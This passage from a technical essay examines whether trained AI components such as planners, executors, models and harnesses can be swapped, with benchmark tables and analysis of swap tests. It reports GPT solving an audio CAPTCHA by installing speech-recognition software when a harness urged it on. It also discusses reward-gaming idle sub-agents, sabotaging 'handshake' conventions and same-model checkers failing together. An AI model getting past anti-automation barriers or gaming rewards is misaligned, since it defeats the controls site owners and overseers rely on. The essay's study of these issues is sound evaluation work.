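| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
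| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries helped a strong model that took over from a weak one, though it still scored lower than it did with its own history. When a weak model took over from a strong one, both kinds of editing roughly halved the score. A summary, like a paraphrase, removes both the sender's style and some useful detail, so either loss could explain the lower score.

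The same principle held when two models alternated four times in one sequence. Choi and colleagues kept the stronger model's history word for word and summarized only the weaker model's. This scored higher than passing on the full history in all 16 settings they tried. In shopping sequences that started with Qwen3.5-4B and alternated with Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, it raised the score from 23.5% to 32.3%.

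The results of swap tests therefore depend on when the swap happens. A model that works well as a substitute from the start of a job may do worse if it takes over halfway, and a weak model that takes over halfway may look better than it is. The definition of replaceability can account for this if the stated distribution of tasks includes partly finished ones and the contract specifies what the replacement inherits.

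### Models and harnesses

A *harness* is the software around a language model that presents tools, manages what stays in its context and turns its outputs into actions. Developers routinely swap the model inside a harness, usually assuming that a stronger model will make a stronger agent.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 66 configurations in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran each of five models in each of four harnesses on three sets of computer tasks, and added two vendors' own combinations, Claude with Claude Code and GPT with Codex. They trained nothing, and it isn't publicly known how much each vendor trained its model inside its own harness. The table gives the percentage of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each combination completed. DSH stands for DeepSeek Harness.

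| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Vendor's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

Claude scores 7.94 points higher than GPT in OpenHands and 30.16 points lower in PI. The interaction contrast for these two models and two harnesses is 57.1 + 60.3 − 30.2 − 49.2, or about 38 points. A change of scale can't explain the interaction, because Claude does better in OpenHands than in PI and GPT does better in PI.

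Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so chance could explain some of these differences. In OpenHands, Claude leads GPT by 36 tasks to 31, a gap that luck could easily produce. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT's 19-task lead in PI. If the tasks are treated as independent, the standard error of the contrast is about 12 points, so a contrast of 38 is hard to dismiss, even though this pair of harnesses is the most striking in the table. There is good evidence that Claude and GPT respond differently to these harnesses, but weaker evidence that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

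Models did not always score highest with their own vendor's harness. Claude scored 7.94 points higher with OpenHands than with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, though Claude Code was its best harness on the other two sets of tasks, by 3.50 and 1.14 points. Codex was never the best harness for GPT. If vendors adapt their models and harnesses to each other, the benefit is too small or too specific to show up consistently in these tests.

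For four of the five models, the best harness also changed from one task set to another. For Kimi it was always openJiuwen, which led by 5.61 to 11.11 points. On Terminal-Bench, GPT completed more tasks in PI, at $4.66 per task, than in DSH, at $19.94 per task. A developer who counts cost as part of J may therefore judge a substitute differently from one who counts only completed tasks.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of another harness, ALE-Claw, in which scores differed more between models than between harnesses. They also cite *The Scaffold Effect*, which found only small changes in the share of tasks solved but up to 40-fold differences in tokens used per task.

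#### What the models relied on

Li and colleagues compared records of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses and found that many of the differences came from ordinary software defaults. The PI harness, for example, puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one. In 34 PI runs on Terminal-Bench and one other set of tasks, the final command never finished. GPT sets a time limit on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI, so the missing default affects it less.

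The software running Kimi can determine whether an omission makes it fail a task. In both PI and openJiuwen, Kimi tried to move a text box in an image with a script that never closed the image-editing program. In PI, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, a 300-second limit stopped the command and returned an error. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that the image was already finished and completed the task. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions, and it ended 48 runs because Kimi kept sending an edit command without its required text.

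A contract could cover most of this, for instance by requiring every command to return a result or an error within a fixed time. However, errors in the connection to Kimi's provider, which are unrelated to fit, cut off 25 of its 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench, and those runs count as failures in the scores.

In one task, a higher score came with behaviour that a developer might not want. While searching a shopping website, GPT met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In openJiuwen, PI and DSH, it stopped and asked the user to solve the CAPTCHA. PI and DSH ended the run there with a score of 0. But openJiuwen automatically sent GPT a message to continue with the original task, and after the second such message GPT installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and scored 1. openJiuwen was therefore the better harness for that task by score,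 but the worse one if the agent should respect a barrier against automation.

#### Training inside a harness

None of these comparisons shows whether training a model inside one harness makes it depend on that harness. Li and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026 that come closer. In one, Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with a minimal harness got much worse when their tools changed, while harness-aware training improved performance in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. In the other, Polar's developers used their training system to train one model through several harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own vendor's harness, and 22.6 points in Codex.

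The difference in the Polar results could mean that the model had already adapted to Qwen Code before the experiment and had little left to learn. Or the model may have started with a higher score in Qwen Code, for whatever reason, and so had less room to improve. A direct test would train copies of one model in two harnesses, run each copy in both and compute the interaction contrast. Because the copies started identical, a clearly positive contrast would have to come from the training.

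## What a passed or failed test shows about the whole system

Suppose a planner and an executor were trained together, and a swap test shows that neither works with a partner from another training run. A developer might conclude that the two have become a single system, and that tests of the planner alone are a poor guide to how the pair will behave.

1. Developers can exchange components that keep an interface contract for others that keep it.
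2. They could not exchange these components without losing more than the stated tolerance.
3. Weak substitutes, arbitrary coordinates and differences in format do not explain the loss.
4. So the components rely on something outside the contract.
5. So developers have to assess the combination as one learned system.

### Where the argument can fail

Step 1 holds only if the contract is demanding enough. Suppose a contract requires a retriever to find a relevant passage for 80% of questions, and the original retriever finds one for 95%. If the generator answers correctly exactly when it has that passage, a substitute that meets the contract can lower the system's accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though neither component has adapted to the other. The quality the contract guarantees therefore has to match the test's tolerance. A contract may also omit something that partner components need,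 such as the time limit on commands missing from the PI harness.

The measurement in step 2 can mislead if training rewarded incompatibility. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, wanted a varied set of Overcooked players. They trained each new convention π_i to score well with itself and badly with the set D of conventions they already had, by minimizing

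−J(π_i, π_i) + α · max_{π\* in D} J(π_i, π\*)

where α sets the weight on incompatibility. This objective can produce *handshakes*. One cook puts a plate in an odd place, and a partner from the same run picks it up. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook sabotages the game. Two agents can therefore score badly together even though they would otherwise divide the work in much the same way.

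Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with *mixed-play*. Each game begins with a random mixture of moves from matched and mixed pairs, then switches without notice to ordinary play for reward, so the agent can no longer infer from a failed handshake that sabotage will be rewarded. Ordinary joint training does not reward failure with unfamiliar partners, so handshakes are mainly a risk when developers train for diversity.

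Step 3 works by ruling out alternatives, but the list of alternatives is never complete. A tester who checks the three listed may still miss others, such as unfamiliar situations or specialization in a different task. Whether messages count as a format or a private code also depends on the contract. If two training runs use the same messages with the labels permuted, a stitching layer can translate between them. Both runs satisfy a contract that requires only a consistent code, but at least one violates a contract that fixes the labels.

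If the first three steps hold, step 4 follows, but it doesn't identify what the components rely on or show that joint training caused the reliance. Even in an experiment that involved no training, Claude and GPT responded very differently to the same harnesses.

#### A lock and its key

A lock and its key show why step 5 needs more support. If a lock has five pins, each with ten possible heights, there are 100,000 possible keys, and almost every swap fails. The swap gap is about as large as it can be, but the pair isn't an agent. Five digits describe everything that must match between the lock and the key, so a locksmith can inspect them separately, and anyone can cut a replacement once those digits are in the contract.

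This suggests an extra test between steps 4 and 5. Developers can write down what they think the contract is missing, build a new component to the expanded contract, and repeat the swap. If the swap works, they can go back to testing components separately. If several attempts fail, they have no usable description of what the pair relies on, and they can learn little about the combination by testing one component.

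"One learned system" can also mean either that developers have to test the pair together or that the pair pursues goals of its own. A failed swap with good controls supports the first claim. Evidence for the second, stronger claim would have to come from the pair's behaviour, for example if it kept finding new routes to the same outcome after experimenters blocked the usual one.

Developers have a reason to test the whole system even when every swap passes. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that what companies deploy is the model together with its harness. For a model with weights θ and an observation o, the policy is

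π_θ(· | o) = LLM_θ(· | harness(o))

and it can choose only actions that the harness offers. Training the same model through another harness therefore gives a different policy in practice. A failed swap mostly removes a saving, because developers can no longer rely on earlier tests of the parts.

### Systems that pass

#### Components with a common ancestor

Many components begin as copies of one pretrained model, so they may share conventions that nobody wrote down. Swapping one of these components for another would then pass the test, even though a substitute with different pretraining might fail.

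Research on *subliminal learning* makes this plausible. A teacher model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, generates sequences of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers acquires the trait. In the original experiments, the effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models. The parallel is loose because the trait passes through training data, not through messages between components in use.

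The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link it to LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Transmission was strongest when the correction was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on details of the context, such as the system prompt. But LoRA is a common way to tune components with limited compute, and Lawton and colleagues used a version of it for all their generators.

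Researchers can miss a hidden channel of this kind if they probe only for the trait they expect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's trait z can affect a different trait z′ in the student more than it affects z itself.

Having one component check another is also less reliable when both come from the same pretrained model. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that an unusual input can make all agents of one kind fail together, and an operator will see unanimous agreement. Zhang describes a similar problem in training, where a verifier and a policy from the same model family drift together until the verifier's reward is uninformative. A swap test should therefore include at least one substitute with different pretraining, as the C-3PO experiments did when they replaced a Qwen generator with Llama and GPT models.

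#### Selection by outcomes

Suppose a system writes ten advertisements and publishes the one that sells best in a trial. Each advertisement has a 20% chance of being misleading, independently of the others, and misleading ones always outsell honest ones. The published advertisement is misleading with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, although testing the writer alone would suggest a rate of 20%. Replacing the writer with another that misleads equally often, or replacing the software that runs the trial, changes nothing, so these swaps pass. A completely honest writer might fail the swap test if J measures sales.

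Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the same pattern on a much larger scale, in stories where humanity dies out without any single human or automated agent causing it. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes his definition of RAAPs as processes "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". His examples include wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain these outcomes better than particular agents do. Critch's extinction stories are hypothetical, but the advertising example needs only a selection rule.

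Rewards for the whole team can have a similar effect. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, trained an *orchestrator*, a model that divides work among sub-agents, with the reward

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The terms reward success at the task, real speedup from parallel work, and sub-agents that finish. Zhang warns that a simple bonus for parallel work can lead an orchestrator to start sub-agents that do nothing useful. Swapping these idle sub-agents would not reveal the problem, because replacing them doesn't change the result. Moonshot reports that it reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, but has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

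#### Rare inputs

The definition of replaceability uses an average, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a mixed pair matches the original except on one task in 1,000, where the original succeeds and the mixed pair always fails. The average loss is 0.1 points, well within any tolerance used so far. A test with 500 random tasks has a 61% chance of including no such task. If a pair completes n random tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks with no failures.

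If those failures are serious, developers can set a separate tolerance for each important type of input and collect enough examples of each. They can also compare answers task by task, because two systems that are each 90% accurate may give different answers on up to 20% of tasks if their mistakes never overlap. Athanasiadis and colleagues scored their stitched networks by agreement with the intact network for this reason.

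#### Training with exchanged partners

Developers can also train a component with many partners to help it work with new ones. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes conventions as sets of policies, C₁ to C_q, that together cover every possible policy. The sets may overlap, because an adaptive policy can follow several conventions and choose one to suit its partner. In a conversation task, each convention could be a language. An agent that speaks English and French would pass every swap with English and French speakers, but it might fail with a Spanish speaker.

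In the experiments, the ConventionPlay agent did about as well as earlier methods with partners that followed a fixed convention, and better with partners that could adapt. The earlier methods often settled on the first convention that worked, while the new agent kept signalling a more valuable one when it detected that its partner could change. That makes it a good teammate, but the experiments did not require its partners to share a single contract.

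An agent can learn to work with unfamiliar partners if its training partners are varied enough. Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent on a diverse set of conventions they had generated, then paired it with people in Overcooked. It scored higher than agents from ordinary self-play and exceeded human-level performance. Because it had not trained with people, this is much stronger evidence that it can work with new partners than a high score with its training partners would be. A developer who swaps partners during training should reserve some partners, preferably of a different kind, for testing.

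### Reading the tests together

The table combines the three types of test for two components that exchange hidden states. For a text interface, the equivalent of a simple stitch is software that converts the new component's messages to the old layout.

| Swap | Simple stitch | Probe for leakage | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Any result | Same content, different coordinates | Stitch an untrained network |
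| Fails | Fails | Any result | Different content, or different use of it | Probe for the content the contract requires |
| Passes | Not needed | Leakage found | Shared convention, or information nobody uses | Replace the signal with its contract value |
| Passes | Succeeds | Nothing found | No dependence detected | Try new substitutes and tasks |

Suppose matched pairs score 90, guessing scores 10, and a swap scores 12. If a linear stitching layer raises the swap's score to 88, the substitute probably carries the same content in other coordinates. Insulla and colleagues endorse the principle that a comparison should not penalize rotation, scaling or shifting, because these leave the information unchanged. The same-content explanation looks good if a stitch from an untrained network scores only 15, but if that stitch scores 80, the stitching layer itself accounts for most of the score. The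 two networks may still use different cues, like the colour and shape networks, so the tester should also use direct matching and the images built from noise.

If the stitch also scores about 12, the next step is to check whether the substitute's signal contains what the contract requires. Suppose the contract requires an object's position. If a probe can read the position accurately, the receiver probably needs it in a form that a linear map can't produce, or training failed to find a good map. If even a powerful probe fails, the substitute probably never extracted the position. In that case a better substitute may be enough, and there is no evidence yet that the original pair had a private code.

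A swap can pass while a probe finds leakage, for example when the score for a striped belly also reveals the bird's species. The tester can then replace each score with the sender's average for "striped" or "not striped". If the system's test score stays at 90, the receiver probably ignores the species. If it falls to 60, the receiver relies on the extra information, and the swap passed because the substitute components supply it too.

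A passed test is evidence only about the substitutes, tasks and probes that were tried. A system that passes with substitutes from ten seeds of one training method could still fail with a component from another company. A system would also pass if the receiving component ignored its input, so the report should include the score with no message.

### What to decide first, and the order of tests

Many choices can change the verdict, and a tester who makes them after seeing the scores can usually find a combination that passes. The written plan should contain:

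- the contract, and the score J, including any costs and behaviour that matter;
- the distribution of tasks, with separate samples of important rare cases;
- the class of substitutes and the tolerance;
- whether anyone may retrain a component or add an adapter;
- the number of training runs, and a rule for discarding failed runs that uses matched scores only;
- the partners and tasks to hold back until the end.

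The tests can then run in this order.

1. Score the matched pairs, and score the receiver with no message and with messages from the wrong task. If these make no difference, the interface is unused and a swap will pass trivially.
2. Check by script everything in the contract that a script can check, and fix differences in format.
3. Swap components between seeds, then between methods and pretrained ancestors. Score each substitute with its own partner too, and run the same swaps on components that trained separately.
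4. If a swap fails, try a simple stitch with its controls, then measure how much retraining restores the score.
5. If the swaps pass, probe the signal, replace it with its contract value, and test the rare cases.
6. Use the held-back partners and tasks once, after all changes to the system are complete.

Swaps come before stitching and probing because they measure replaceability directly, while the other tests help explain the result. The main expense is training several complete systems. With only one training run, developers can do the first two steps, try off-the-shelf substitutes, and probe the signal, but they can't tell whether a second run would produce the same convention.

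### Whether replaceability costs performance

Richard Ngo expected systems that learn their own interfaces to outcompete systems restricted to interfaces that people specify. Two studies of planning agents seem to have opposite findings on whether training parts separately hurts performance.

In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write plans and carry them out. It first learned to follow plans from DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then to write its own, and finally to do both for a shared reward. For comparison, they trained two copies of the same starting model separately, one as planner and one as executor. They averaged the scores over six benchmarks.

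| Starting model | One model for both jobs | Separate planner and executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.53 | 64.36 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 70.43 | 65.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.77 | 67.11 |

The average drop is 3.9 points, or 5.63% of the unified model's score. But the separate models skipped the final stage, which trained the two jobs to work together, so the experiment can't show whether the drop comes from missing that stage or from splitting the weights. DeepSeek-V3 also scored the models during training and judged the final results, so part of the unified model's lead may come from extra training towards outputs that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

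In *Planner Matters!* (2026), Wenyi Wu, Zhu and colleagues built web-browsing agents from a planner, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager. They compared reinforcement learning on the planner alone, on the actor alone, and on one set of weights shared by both. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on four websites.

| Website | Planner trained | Actor trained | Both trained, with shared weights |
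|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Google Maps | 58.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Coursera | 38.1 | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Allrecipes | 28.9 | 22.2 | 13.3 |

Training the planner alone averaged 48.5%, compared with 40.9% for joint training. Joint training was ahead on Coursera, but only by about two tasks, since the percentages suggest about 40 tasks per site. Wu and colleagues think joint training did worse because one set of weights had to learn two competing jobs. They did not try joint training with separate weights, which they say might avoid the problem but take about twice the resources. That untested setup matters most for replaceability, because a planner and an actor that share weights are not separate parts.

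The two results may be compatible. When Lu and colleagues combined the rewards from all three stages from the start, the average fell from 69.58 to 67.27, and they also blamed conflicting demands on the model. Sharing weights may therefore help when training introduces the jobs one at a time and hurt when it introduces them together.

Neither comparison included a swap, so neither measured the cost of replaceability. Separately trained parts may still fit only each other, and a planner that trained with a frozen actor may have adapted to that actor's particular weaknesses. For a tolerance e, the cost is

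max J(A, B) − max { J(A, B) : A and B are both replaceable within e }

where both maxima cover the systems that developers could build with the same resources. The studies offer rough estimates of the first term and nothing on the second.

Making components exchangeable reduced performance by very different amounts in the experiments that measured both. Other-Play in Hanabi and the shared heads of Gygli and colleagues caused almost no loss, while the Overcooked agents lost most of their self-play score with the learned transformations.

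In the RAG comparison, joint training improved the retriever but not the system's answers. On HotPotQA, the jointly trained retrievers of Lawton and colleagues found about 24% of the relevant passages in their top five results, against 21.4% for independently trained ones, but the answers were about equally accurate. Neither method had ideal settings, because the learning rates for joint training were taken from the two-phase experiments, and Lawton and colleagues think larger training batches could have improved the independent retriever.

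A direct experiment would give the planner and executor separate weights and train them jointly in one condition and independently in another, with the same starting models and the same amount of compute. A pairing matrix for each method would show how well matched pairs score and how far scores drop after a swap. The experiment would also need to be repeated on progressively harder tasks to see whether the gap between the two methods grows, because Ngo's objection concerns much harder work than short answers and web browsing.
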